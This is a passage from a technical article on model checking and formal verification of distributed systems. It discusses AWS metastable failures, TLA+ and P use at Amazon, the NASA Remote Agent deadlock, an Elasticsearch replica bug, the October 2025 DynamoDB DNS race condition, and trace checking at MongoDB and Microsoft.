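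The methods AWS was using at the time would probably have missed the 35-step bug before launch, but Rath said customers might eventually have run into it.

### Slowdowns that feed on themselves

Newcombe and colleagues report that their method did not show that the code matched the design, and that engineers had to judge which features of the real system to include in the model. They were most concerned about a kind of failure the method could not address, in which every part of the system follows its rules. A server slows down briefly, and clients stop waiting and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the server further, so more clients do the same. The slowdown continues after its original cause has gone, and engineers call this a metastable failure.

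In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and had a queue with room for 150. Its clients normally sent 5 new requests a second. Each client waited 5 seconds for an answer before retrying, up to five times. For ten minutes, the clients sent 15 new requests a second, and the queue filled up. A full queue took 15 seconds to clear, so clients timed out long before their answers arrived. Because each request could reach the server up to six times, 5 new requests a second could become 30. The server did not recover in the 30 minutes simulated after the surge, even though new requests needed only half its capacity.

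The server did recover when its queue was limited to 35 requests. The longest wait is then about 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers before they give up.

Ordinary safety and liveness properties do not catch this kind of slowdown. The server never reaches a forbidden state, and it keeps making progress, so "every request eventually gets an answer" may still be true. An accurate model would immediately violate a rule that every answer must arrive within, say, one second, because AWS's disks, networks and operating systems do not guarantee response times. The engineers also accept short delays and object only to long ones. In 2014 they knew of no practical way to predict such slowdowns from a model.

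*Metastable Failures in the Wild* attributes at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures.

Researchers at AWS and elsewhere have since made some progress with a different kind of model. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a server by how many requests are in the system and how many are waiting to be retried, and assigns a rate to each change in these numbers. A model checker determines whether a system can reach a bad state. This method instead estimates how long the system will stay in one, and so which settings make recovery slow. The first analysis takes milliseconds, so engineers can try many queue sizes and timeouts and save slow tests on real servers for the risky ones.

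The model replaces individual timers and retries with averages, so the researchers have to adjust it to match detailed simulations. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that some metastable failures do not involve overload. A model built around queues could easily miss those.

### Adoption since 2014

By 2014, seven AWS teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers, from beginners to the most senior, got useful results within two or three weeks.

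Later accounts suggest that TLA+ did not spread so easily. Brooker and Desai write that many engineers outside the first teams struggled to learn it because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The early users were mostly people with a hard problem and the motivation to teach themselves, so the two or three weeks they took to learn TLA+ may not be typical. *TLA+ at AWS* (Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche, 2023) raises the same possibility. Because many engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, AWS turned to P, a language that Desai and others had introduced in 2013, in which engineers describe a design as communicating state machines. AWS has developed P since 2019, and teams working on S3, DynamoDB, EBS and Aurora have used it.

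They also report that a search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, but they describe TLA+ use at AWS as "still grassroots and ad hoc". Typically, an engineer with a difficult concurrency problem learns TLA+, writes a model, fixes the protocol and moves on. The model then stays the same while other engineers change the code. DynamoDB is an exception. Elhemali and colleagues say that when a new feature affects the replication protocol, engineers add it to the specification and check the specification again.

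In April 2024 Brooker listed Aurora, DynamoDB, Lambda and EBS among the services still using TLA+. After DynamoDB's outage in October 2025, Andrew (2025) wrote in the TLA+ mailing list thread *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* that Amazon seemed, to an outsider, to have largely moved from TLA+ to P. Use of the two languages has overlapped within AWS, where engineers modeled the Aurora commit protocol in both.

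## Modelled bugs that later appeared in use: a NASA spacecraft and Elasticsearch

Intel's engineers believed that about 20 of the Pentium 4's bugs would have escaped every other check, and Rath believed the same of DynamoDB's 35-step bug. Nobody could confirm these judgements, because the engineers fixed the bugs before customers encountered them. A later failure in a running system is a better test. In NASA's Remote Agent, a model checker found an error before launch, and an error of the same form later stopped the software in space. In Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, TLC found a bug that a user later reported.

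### The Remote Agent's executive

The Remote Agent was an experimental program that could run a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from the ground. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it for Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule of tasks, an executive carried it out, and a third component diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

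The executive ran many tasks at once, and they could conflict, for example when one needed the camera on and another needed it off. Each task had to lock a property, such as "camera on", in a shared table before making it true. A separate database recorded what was actually true on board. If a locked property unexpectedly stopped being true, the table and the database no longer matched. A background process, the daemon, compared the two after every change and interrupted any task that relied on the broken property.

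In April and May 1997, a group at Ames analysed this part of the executive with SPIN. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes the analysis, and *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) compares it with what happened in space. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line Promela model by keeping the operations on the lock table, dropping most other details, and allowing only a few tasks and properties. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about another week. The searches were small, typically 3,000 to 200,000 states, and SPIN finished each in 20 seconds or less.

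The group checked two rules: a task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked property breaks, every task that relies on it must eventually stop. It found five errors: one violated the first rule, three violated the second, and one only made some code run twice. All except the last depended on an unexpected interleaving.

The error in releasing locks occurred because the release itself was not protected from interruption. The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but if the daemon interrupted a task just as it was about to release one, the task ended and the lock stayed in place.

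The group had simplified the program informally, without proving that the model kept all its errors, so they may have missed some. But every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code. The Remote Agent's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors any other way.

### A signal that wakes nobody

One of the errors was in the daemon, which slept until a signal woke it when the table or the database changed. But a change could come while the daemon was awake and running a check, and a signal has no effect on a process that is not asleep. The programmers had foreseen this, so they made every signal also add one to a counter. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counters with the total it had last read. If the total had changed, it ran another check instead of sleeping.

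That still left a gap between the comparison and the sleep:

1. The daemon checks the table against the database and finds no disagreement.
2. It looks at the counters. They have not changed, so its next instruction is to go to sleep.
3. Before it carries out that instruction, a property breaks. The signal increases a counter but wakes nobody, because the daemon is not yet asleep.
4. The daemon goes to sleep.

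The fault now goes unnoticed until some other change wakes the daemon. As in the lost update, a process acts on a value that has changed since it read it. The Ames group suggested putting the comparison and the start of the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999. It had met 70% of the experiment's objectives by 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when it became clear that the software had failed to carry out a command. The Remote Agent's executive was stuck, though its other components and the spacecraft were working normally.

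The cause was a deadlock between two processes that took turns signalling each other. At least one of them used the same test as the daemon, again without a critical section. That process found no new signal and was about to sleep when the other sent its signal and began waiting for a reply. Because the first process was not yet asleep, the signal did not wake it. It then went to sleep without replying, so each process was waiting for the other. In the 1997 error, a later change could still have woken the daemon, but here the only process that could send the next signal was itself waiting.

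Havelund and colleagues call the two errors isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. The 1997 analysis could not have caught the second error, because the programmers wrote the code containing it after the analysis ended. The Ames group had also set out to evaluate model checking, not to validate the Remote Agent, and lacked the resources to model the whole executive. The programmers had acknowledged the 1997 errors, but the same mistake still appeared in the new code.

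Over 18 months, engineers ran many variations of the Remote Agent's planned scenarios on simple testbeds and fixed between 100 and 200 bugs. The most realistic testbeds ran in real time and were heavily overbooked, so engineers used them only for the expected scenarios and some tests of performance and timing. The deadlock never appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing at JPL, or in thousands of runs on the testbeds. However, NASA did not hold the Remote Agent to the testing standards for flight software, because it was an experiment that a single command could switch off.

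The deadlock appeared within 20 hours in space. If the risk per hour had been the same as on the ground, a single failure in the combined 320 hours of ground testing and flight would have had only about a 6% chance of falling in the last 20. This is weak evidence that conditions in flight made the bad ordering more likely. Havelund and colleagues point out that scheduling is very sensitive to the operating system and to whatever else is running. If flight conditions did make the difference, many more hours on the same testbed might not have revealed the error.

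The Remote Agent's engineers found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a patch. The mission team decided not to send it because they had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. On Friday the unpatched software ran for another six hours and met the remaining objectives.

### A weekend search for the error

After the failure, the Ames group tried to find the error without knowing what it was. The Remote Agent's engineers gave them the executive's source code on Friday and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group set itself a deadline of Monday, when the engineers would return from mission control.

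The group split into two teams. On Friday afternoon the first team began reading the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday afternoon it gave these lines to the second team and explained how they worked, but did not say where it thought the error was. The second team spent most of its time understanding the code and had a small model in Java by Sunday morning. It checked the model with Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built after the 1997 analysis to translate Java programs into Promela for SPIN. The check found a deadlock, the same one that had happened in flight.

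The group already knew that the error involved a "handshaking" exchange between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both teams also recognized the pattern from 1997, which helped greatly in narrowing the search. People found the suspicious code by reading it, and the model checker then showed that it could deadlock.

Knowing where to look also made the modelling much faster. Simplifying the suspicious code took about two hours, compared with the 12 person-weeks of modelling in 1997. To find the deadlock before launch, engineers would have needed a model covering much more of the executive, or a reason to suspect those 700 lines. Searching the new code for the pattern behind the 1997 error could have given them that reason.

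Even the small model would have had infinitely many states, because the signal counter in the real program could grow without limit. The group therefore made the counter count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. Three signals in a row would then look like none, so this could in principle produce a false alarm. They later built a tool that replaces such counters with true-or-false conditions, such as whether two counters are equal. It uses an automatic prover to work out how each step of the program changes these conditions.

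### A deleted document that comes back

As in DynamoDB, one copy of the data receives each change and passes it on to the others. Elasticsearch calls that copy the primary and the others replicas. Changes may reach a replica out of order, so it must recognize old changes that arrive late. If a user adds a document and then deletes it, the replica may receive the deletion first. The replica keeps a record of the deletion, called a tombstone, so it can ignore the late addition. According to a reply in the forum thread *Data A first delete then index but version conflict*, Elasticsearch keeps these records only for a limited time.

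In *Replicas out of sync*, another thread on the forum of Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, a user of version 5.4.0 described copies of data that kept going out of sync. David Turner, an Elastic engineer, replied that the company had seen very occasional reports of this and had reproduced something similar only by simulating very strange network failures. The user's logs showed that some documents were deleted almost as soon as they were added, and that the two operations reached the replica in the wrong order, which the replica did not correct.

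The user let Elasticsearch generate the documents' identifiers, which suggests how this could happen. A newly generated identifier cannot belong to an existing document, so Elasticsearch can save time by adding the document without looking for earlier changes to it. This is safe on the primary, but it can fail on a replica:

1. The primary adds a document with a new identifier and sends the addition to the replica.
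2. The user deletes the document, and the primary sends the deletion too.
3. The deletion reaches the replica first.
4. The addition arrives. The replica treats the document as new and stores it without checking for a deletion.

The replica now holds a document that the primary has deleted, so search results may depend on which copy answers the query. Elastic's release notes for version 6.3.0 include a change that turns this shortcut off when the replica has already received a later ordinary operation.

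### The bug that TLC found first

Elastic's engineers used PlusCal to study two known bugs in the component that handles tombstones and late writes. Welsch reports in *Using TLA+ for fun and profit in the development of Elasticsearch* that they modelled the existing code and that TLC led them to a third, previously unknown bug, which they "only later observed in the wild."

Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+, tells what is almost certainly the same story in more detail in a posting that Lamport reproduces. In March 2018, Turner wrote a TLA+ model and found a bug in version 6.2 that no user had yet run into. Elastic fixed it in April for version 6.3. A user still on version 6.2.4 then reported a bizarre concurrency bug whose cause exactly matched the case in the model.

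Neither Welsch nor Wayne describes the steps that led to the failure. The most likely fix is a change titled "Never leave stale delete tombstones in version map", which Elastic (2018) listed for version 6.3 in its news summary of 27 April. The version map is an in-memory table that Elasticsearch uses to look up recent changes to a document. If this was the fix, the failure probably began when a user deleted a document and then added it again. The tombstone, which recorded the deletion, would have stayed in the table and later led Elasticsearch to treat the document as still deleted.

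The bug TLC caught may have been fairly new, rather than one that had survived years of use. According to Elastic's release notes, version 6.2.0 had changed how the version map worked so that documents could be added faster, and that change may have introduced the bug.

Elastic (2016) warns that the formal models in its collection can differ substantially from the software. The user's report suggests that the model matched the software on this point.

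Welsch also describes a bug in how Elasticsearch saves its settings and other shared information to disk. Randomized tests found it only after running for months. When the engineers modelled the code, TLC found the bug within seconds. The engineers already knew about this bug, as with the S3 bug that Munteanu modelled at Amazon.

### How much a later failure proves

When a modelled bug later causes a failure in use, the failure shows that the ordering of events the model checker found can happen in practice, which a sceptic could otherwise doubt. By contrast, most of the testimony that Lamport collects from other TLA+ users rests on their belief that tests would have missed a bug.

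The Elasticsearch case is the closer match, because modelling revealed the bug in the same code before anyone reported the failure. But the public accounts give few details and omit how much the faulty code had been tested. The Remote Agent case is much better documented, including the hours of testing, but the error in flight was similar but not identical to the one found with SPIN.

Neither case shows how often bugs found by model checking would cause trouble if left unfixed. Measuring that would require tracking many such bugs in software that people kept using without the fixes. Engineers normally fix the bugs they find, so a bug found this way can later appear in use only by accident, such as when programmers repeat the mistake in unchecked code or a customer has not yet upgraded.

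Secrecy also keeps the number of known cases small. Bruce (2018), in *Simple Concurrent/Distributed example with an implementation*, asked the TLA+ mailing list for a simple system with public code in which TLA+ had found a design problem. Wayne replied that most current users work on proprietary projects, and that they tend to apply TLA+ to new designs or systems with known bugs and rarely look for bugs in systems that seem to work.

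The public cases are not a fair sample, because people retell them precisely because a modelled bug later appeared in use. If TLC had found a bug in Elasticsearch 6.2 that no user ever ran into, there would have been little to report. The two cases therefore show that some of these bugs occur in practice, but not that most would. Even a bug that has already caused one failure may be too rare to matter for a particular system. Deep Space 1's managers judged an untested patch to be riskier than leaving the bug in place, and the deadlock did not recur during the six hours on Friday.

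## The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

DynamoDB's engineers had model checked its replication protocol, but another part of the service still had a race condition. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB, and most could not do so again for more than two and a half hours. The fault was in the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that turns a service's name into the numeric addresses of its machines.

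Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB and failed with it. Some customers had trouble starting new virtual servers until the following afternoon because the systems that launch them had to work through a backlog.

AWS's official account is its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the failure in more detail at a conference. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

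### The Planner and the three Enactors

DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which spread incoming requests across its servers. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers' health and capacity. It periodically writes a new plan listing the load balancers and the share of traffic each should receive. Another program, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in separate data-centre zones so that the system keeps running if one fails.

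Each region has several endpoints, the names through which customers connect. An Enactor picks up the latest plan and checks once that it is newer than the plan applied before it. Then, for each endpoint in turn, it builds a complete new set of records and points the endpoint to that set. The old sets remain for a while in case an operator needs to restore one. After updating every endpoint, the Enactor runs a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it just applied.

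Each endpoint also has a lock, so that only one Enactor changes it at a time. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but this system had to work while DynamoDB was down. The engineers therefore made the lock a text record in Route 53 containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Every update deletes this record and creates it again in the same transaction as its changes to the endpoint, so an Enactor that no longer holds the lock cannot change anything. An Enactor that fails to get the lock waits and tries again. According to Howard, the engineers believed the system was safe without locks and added them to make its behaviour easier to reason about.

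### How the address record became empty

The locks cover each endpoint's update, but the Enactor checks the plan's freshness only once, before the first endpoint. By the time it reaches the last one, the result may be out of date. This is a check-then-act error: a program tests a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed. AWS gives this sequence:

1. The first Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, and it is. The Enactor starts on the endpoints but has to retry several of them.
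2. The Planner meanwhile produces many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor picks up one of these and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor starts its clean-up.
5. The first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and writes its old plan over the newer one.
6. The second Enactor's clean-up deletes the old plan, because it is many versions behind the one that Enactor has just applied.

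The regional endpoint now pointed to a plan that no longer existed. DNS servers answered requests for DynamoDB's address without reporting an error, but their responses contained no addresses.

AWS's report attributes the first Enactor's lateness to "unusually high delays", a phrase that Howard later called too ambiguous. When several Enactors compete for a lock, each should lose about equally often. This time one Enactor lost several times in a row, and the waits between attempts put it further behind. The engineers had considered that an Enactor might install a slightly older plan, which the next update would correct, but they had not considered that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete.

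Howard doubted that ordinary tests would have found the race. A unit test might run a million times without triggering it, and an engineer who saw the test fail might rerun it, see it pass and blame a temporary glitch.

### Why the Enactors could not repair it

An empty record should have lasted only until an Enactor installed the next plan. But each update also changes a rollback record, which identifies the previously active plan for operators. The Enactor changes both records in one transaction, so either both changes succeed or neither does. With the active plan gone, the Enactor tried to point the rollback record at nothing, and its code could not handle that. Every later update failed on all three Enactors. Operators restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m., and customers' connections came back over the next 15 minutes as cached empty answers expired.

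The blog post *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) identifies five mechanisms that contributed to the outage, all meant to make the system more reliable: the multiple Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Testing each mechanism separately would not have revealed how they interacted.

*DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the real bug was the Enactors' inability to recover, and that the race only exposed it. To switch plans, an Enactor only has to read the endpoint's old value, copy it to the rollback record and write the new value. None of these steps should require the old value to point to something that exists. If Amazon's explanation is complete, an operator who deleted the wrong record by hand would have caused the same outage.

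This is a fair account of why the outage lasted so long. Howard also said that DynamoDB would otherwise have recovered very quickly, though he thought it would still have been a very large event. The race emptied the record, which violated a safety property. The rollback code then violated the liveness property that an empty record is eventually refilled. AWS has not explained why the code failed on a missing plan.

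### The race in TLA+

Waqas Younas, a software engineer, built a small Promela model from AWS's report, with one Planner and two Enactors. As Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, recounts, SPIN found the race after storing 23,201 states. The distributed-systems researcher Murat Demirbas, in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, then simplified the model and rewrote it in TLA+. It leaves out the locks and has only one endpoint. Its variables are:

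| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| latest_plan | The newest plan the Planner has made |
| plan_channel | The queue of plans waiting for an Enactor |
| current_plan | The active plan, to which DNS points |
| highest_plan_applied | The newest plan that any Enactor has applied |
| plan_deleted | Which plans the clean-up has deleted |
| processing | The plan each Enactor is working on |
| pc | Each Enactor's position: 0 for idle, 1 for ready to apply, 2 for ready to clean up |

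The Planner has a single action, which adds the next plan to the queue until it reaches a fixed maximum. An Enactor has three:

- **Receive.** An idle Enactor takes the plan at the front of the queue.
- **Apply.** If nobody has deleted that plan, the Enactor makes it the active one. Otherwise it drops the plan and becomes idle.
- **Clean up.** The Enactor marks old plans as deleted and becomes idle.

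The invariant, NeverDeleteActive, requires that the active plan is never a deleted one. If 0 means that no plan is active yet, this is

current_plan > 0 ⇒ ¬plan_deleted[current_plan].

Suppose the clean-up deletes every plan at least two versions older than the one just applied. Demirbas's violating trace then looks like this:

| Step | Action | Enactor 1's plan | Enactor 2's plan | Active plan | Deleted |
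|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Planner issues plans 1, 2 and 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | Enactor 1 receives plan 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 5 | Enactor 2 receives plan 2 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| 6 | Enactor 2 applies plan 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 7 | Enactor 2 cleans up; plan 1 is recent enough to stay | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| 8 | Enactor 2 receives plan 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – |
| 9 | Enactor 2 applies plan 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | – |
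| 10 | Enactor 1 applies plan 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | – |
| 11 | Enactor 2 cleans up and deletes plan 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |

Demirbas's Apply action tests only whether the plan still exists, so the model has no freshness check. Adding Amazon's one-time freshness check to the Receive action would not prevent this trace, because no Enactor had applied a plan yet at step 4, so plan 1 would have passed the check.

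The model reproduces the empty record but not the long outage. It has no rollback record, so an Enactor can apply the next plan and repair the damage. Finding the second fault would have required adding the rollback record to the model and checking a liveness property.

### A version of the model with no race

Demirbas first asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+. The translation made the Enactor's whole job a single atomic step, so the race could not occur. Plans leave the queue in order, and each Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up before anything else could happen. The active plan was therefore always the newest one received, and the clean-up deleted only older ones. The race appeared once Demirbas split the job into three actions.

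A model checker can find only the races that the engineer's choice of steps allows, as with the shared counter under a single PlusCal label. Splitting every action as finely as possible is also a poor choice, because each extra step adds states to search.

A model can safely treat several actions as one step only if the real system guarantees that nothing can happen between them. Route 53's transactions guarantee this for an update to one endpoint, so Apply can be one step. Amazon's system did not guarantee it between the freshness check and the update, or between the update and the clean-up.

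Younas fixed the race in his model by making the relevant statements atomic, which takes one keyword in Promela. The same feature hid the race in ChatGPT's translation, but here it represents a proposed change to the system that engineers would have to implement. With three Enactors in different zones, that would require something like a lock that covers the whole job, and Howard said the team had decided against locks that stretch across endpoints because they would add complexity.

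A smaller change, repeating the freshness check inside the Apply step, would also work in the model. The number of the active plan could then never go down. When an Enactor cleaned up after plan *n*, the active plan would be *n* or newer, so the clean-up, which deletes only plans older than *n*, could not delete it. A real system would need an exception for operators who deliberately go back to an old plan. Howard does not say how Amazon fixed the race.

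### What Amazon had modelled

A week after the outage, a member of the TLA+ mailing list asked why TLA+ had not prevented it, since DynamoDB uses TLA+. In the thread where Andrew Helwer described Amazon's shift to P, Felipe Oliveira Carvalho replied that using TLA+ in DynamoDB does not mean checking everything with it. He suggested that nobody saw a problem with checking DNS records and then updating them in separate steps because this had worked for so long.

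Howard confirmed that "we didn't have a formal model for this system", although the team had many for other parts of DynamoDB. He wished they had thought to build one, but did not say how they chose what to model.

After the outage, the engineers built a TLA+ model to validate their fix before turning the DNS automation back on. They worked from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant. The model showed that the original design was correct, but the code had since departed from it in small details, some of which had created the race. Howard concluded that a model built at the beginning would not necessarily have helped. He did not say which details had changed, or when.

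By 22 October the engineers had fixed the race and validated the fix, partly by using Amazon Q to compare the model with the code. They deployed it to the first region on 24 October and to the last by 28 October. Until then the automation stayed off in every region, because the same race could have occurred in any of them.

### Whether the method failed

The outage is poor evidence against model checking, because nobody had applied it to the DNS system. Neither AWS's report nor Howard attributes the outage to the replication protocol, which engineers had model-checked.

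The outage is better evidence of how hard it is to choose what to check. Three programs were writing to the same DNS records, and any of them could delete a plan that another was about to use. AWS's engineers mostly modelled problems they already recognized as difficult, and updating DNS records looks like routine administration. Howard described such systems as consensus algorithms in disguise, meaning that they are really ways for several machines to agree on one value. The possible damage was also a reason to look more closely, since customers across a whole region depended on a single record to reach the database.

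Other engineers had used TLA+ on DNS systems. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) describes how a Microsoft engineer who had joined the team behind Azure's DNS service in 2017 specified a system for coordinating snapshots. The model revealed a bug that took 12 steps to occur and that ordinary testing would have missed. The engineer had introduced the bug while trying to optimize the system. Amazon's race condition also came from a change to a sound design. To catch it, the DynamoDB team would have needed to update a model of the DNS system with each such change, as it does for the replication protocol, and to recognize which changes mattered.

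The two public models cannot show that this would have worked, because Younas and Demirbas knew what they were looking for. On 29 October Helwer doubted that anyone outside Amazon had enough detail to reproduce the bug. Younas published his model the next day, but he had worked out the failing sequence from AWS's report before writing the model, and he acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. His first invariant, that DNS must still work if an older plan is active after a newer one, closely described the accident. He found the simpler rule, that the active plan must never be deleted, by rereading the report.

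Hindsight may have mattered less for the rule than this suggests. An engineer who knew nothing of the outage could easily have required that DynamoDB's name always resolve to an address. The engineer also wouldn't have needed to imagine an Enactor losing a lock several times in a row, because in such a model any process can pause for any length of time between steps.

Hindsight probably mattered more for deciding what to put in the model and how finely to divide it. Demirbas knew that the race existed, so when the translated model could not produce it, he knew the model was wrong. An engineer who had written the same model before the outage would have seen the check succeed.

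## Checking that the code matches the verified design

AWS's model of its DNS automation showed that the original design was correct but the code had since departed from it. Amazon's engineers had long known this could happen, and when they heard about TLA+, they usually asked how anyone could know that the running code implements the design TLC has checked. Newcombe and colleagues replied in 2015 that they did not know, but that a checked design was still worth having because coding mistakes are very unlikely to cancel out design mistakes.

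Engineers have narrowed the gap between the verified design and the code by comparing what a program does with what its specification allows, or by proving properties of the program itself.

### P and PObserve

A design in P consists of state machines that send one another messages. For each state, the engineer writes how the machine responds to a particular message. It may update its variables, send messages or move to another state. The P checker then runs the machines in many different orders. According to Brooker and Desai, this way of thinking is familiar to Amazon's programmers, most of whom build services that communicate by messages.

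S3's engineers used P for a large change that Amazon announced in 2020. Until then, a program that stored a new version of a file in S3 and immediately read it back might get the old version. Amazon wanted every read to return the latest completed write, which meant changing the protocols of the index that S3 uses to find data. Model checking helped the team remove several design bugs early on and gave them the confidence to include risky optimizations.

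In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which checks whether the P specification allows the events recorded in logs from tests and production. In production, it can detect an error only after it has happened. On the DNS system, such a check could have revealed that a clean-up had deleted the active plan, but customers would already have lost their connections. During testing, it can catch errors before release, and it compares each run with the whole specification rather than with the few results the test's author thought to check.

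### ShardStore's reference models

The engineers of ShardStore, the program that stores customers' data on S3's disks, put the specification inside the code, which is about 44,000 lines of Rust and which they change constantly. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the engineers specified ShardStore's components with reference models, which are much simpler programs that should give the same answers. For example, ShardStore's index is a tree spread across memory and disk that background tasks keep reorganizing, and its reference model is an ordinary hash table. The reference models total 450 lines.

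A property-based test generates a random sequence of operations, such as writing a value, reading it, reorganizing the disk and restarting. It applies each operation to both programs and compares the results. The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment. Purely random reads would seldom use a key that the test had written, so the team biases the tests toward keys already in use. It also biases them toward data sizes close to that of a disk page, where bugs are common. Imitating the mix of requests from real customers made no difference.

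When a sequence fails, the tool keeps shortening it as long as the shorter version still fails. It reduced one failing sequence from 61 operations with nine crashes to six operations with one crash.

For tests with crashes, the reference model also defines which recent writes ShardStore may lose. These tests found a bug in a planned change to the task that reclaims disk space. ShardStore stores data in chunks, each of which starts with a two-byte marker and a random identifier and ends with the same identifier. The bug could occur when a crash cut off the last two bytes of a chunk and ShardStore then wrote a new chunk starting where those bytes had been. If the lost bytes were the same as the new chunk's marker, the damaged chunk looked complete. The task then skipped the new chunk because it overlapped the damaged one, and ShardStore lost valid data. Two random bytes have a 1 in 65,536 chance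 of matching the marker, and the bug also required a chunk of the right length and a crash at the right moment.

For concurrency, the engineers used two tools that control the scheduling of the real code, as CHESS does. Loom tries every interleaving of a small piece of code. Larger tests have tens of thousands of atomic steps or more, so a tool called Shuttle samples their interleavings at random. Loom found this race in the index:

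1. A background task called compaction writes a new chunk to an area of the disk but has not yet added it to the list of chunks in use.
2. The reclaiming task starts on the same area. It moves the chunks on the list elsewhere, drops the new one because nothing refers to it, and clears the area.
3. Compaction resumes and adds the new chunk to the list, although its data is gone.

In the DNS race, too, a clean-up deleted something that another process was about to use. ShardStore's engineers fixed their race by having compaction lock the area until it has updated the list.

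The checks kept 16 issues out of production. Five occurred in ordinary operation, five involved crashes and six involved concurrency. Judging by their descriptions, two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models rather than in ShardStore.

The method can miss bugs because it checks most behaviour by sampling rather than exhaustively. It also doesn't test crashes combined with concurrency, because the team found no effective way to automate that. A reviewer caught one bug that the tests should have found, in code that runs only when a cache lacks the requested data. The tests missed it because they all used such a large cache that this code rarely ran.

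Two formal methods specialists worked on the checks for nine months, and a third worked on them for three months. They first wrote models in modeling languages such as SPIN's, then switched to Rust so that ShardStore's own engineers could maintain them. The unit tests use the reference models in place of real components, so a developer who adds a feature often has to update the model too. By 2021, people without a background in formal methods were the last to have edited 18% of the lines in the models and checks.

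### MongoDB's attempts

A reference model works best when each operation has one right answer, but a protocol that runs on several servers can correctly respond in many ways, depending on which messages arrive first. For such a protocol, engineers can instead record a trace of the real system and use TLC to check whether the specification allows it. Logs rarely contain every variable, so many complete behaviours may fit one trace. The trace passes if the specification allows at least one of them.

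Engineers at the database company MongoDB tried to check that their code matched the design of the protocol that copies data between their servers. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) reports that they gave up after ten weeks of engineering work. They had hoped to check traces from more than 400 tests but reached only six. Five of the six tests were handwritten, and one of those five produced a trace that passed.

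Recording a consistent trace was the hardest part. The specification treats each server as doing one thing at a time, but the real server runs many threads that guard their data with a hierarchy of locks. To record its state at one moment, the logging code sometimes needed these locks in an order that could have caused a deadlock. It also had to write each entry before other servers could see the change it described; otherwise, effects would appear in the log before their causes. Solving both problems took about a month.

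The specification was also too abstract. It was written to study one aspect of replication, so servers elected a leader in a single step and there was never more than one. In the real database, two leaders can briefly coexist. One randomized test produced a trace of nearly 2,700 events that violated the specification after four steps, because of a database flaw that the engineers already knew about and planned to fix later. TLC could not check the rest of the trace.

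The engineers added or changed 252 of the specification's 345 lines to bring it closer to the code. The number of states rose from about 42,000 to 371,000, and the time to check them rose from two seconds to 14 minutes. They estimated that each further specification would take nearly as much work as this one.

The same engineers succeeded with the opposite method, generating tests from a specification. MongoDB's Realm database lets people edit data offline and merges their changes later. The company was rewriting the server in another language, and both versions had to merge changes exactly the same way. An engineer translated the merge rules for lists, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+ almost line by line.

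TLC soon crashed on one of the rules. If one user swapped two elements while another moved an element, the merge could run forever. The C++ code had the same bug, which extensive randomized testing had missed.

The team dropped the swap operation and turned every remaining case with three users and a three-element list into a test. On such a list, a user can replace an element in 3 places, insert one in 4, move one in 6 ways, erase one of 3, or clear the list. That makes 17 choices for each user and 17³ = 4,913 tests. The C++ code passed all of these tests, which covered all 86 branches of the merge code. The existing handwritten tests covered 18 branches, and about eight million runs of a random tester covered 79.

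This project took one engineer a month. The merge code was small and always gave the same result for the same input, and the specification followed it closely. The replication code had none of these advantages.

### Microsoft's consensus protocol

Microsoft's engineers got trace checking to work on a protocol much like MongoDB's. Their Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs services such as a tamper-proof ledger on several servers, or nodes. The nodes agree on a common log of transactions through a modified version of Raft, a widely used protocol in which an elected leader sends new entries to the others. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, list six serious bugs, all in a system that customers were already using:

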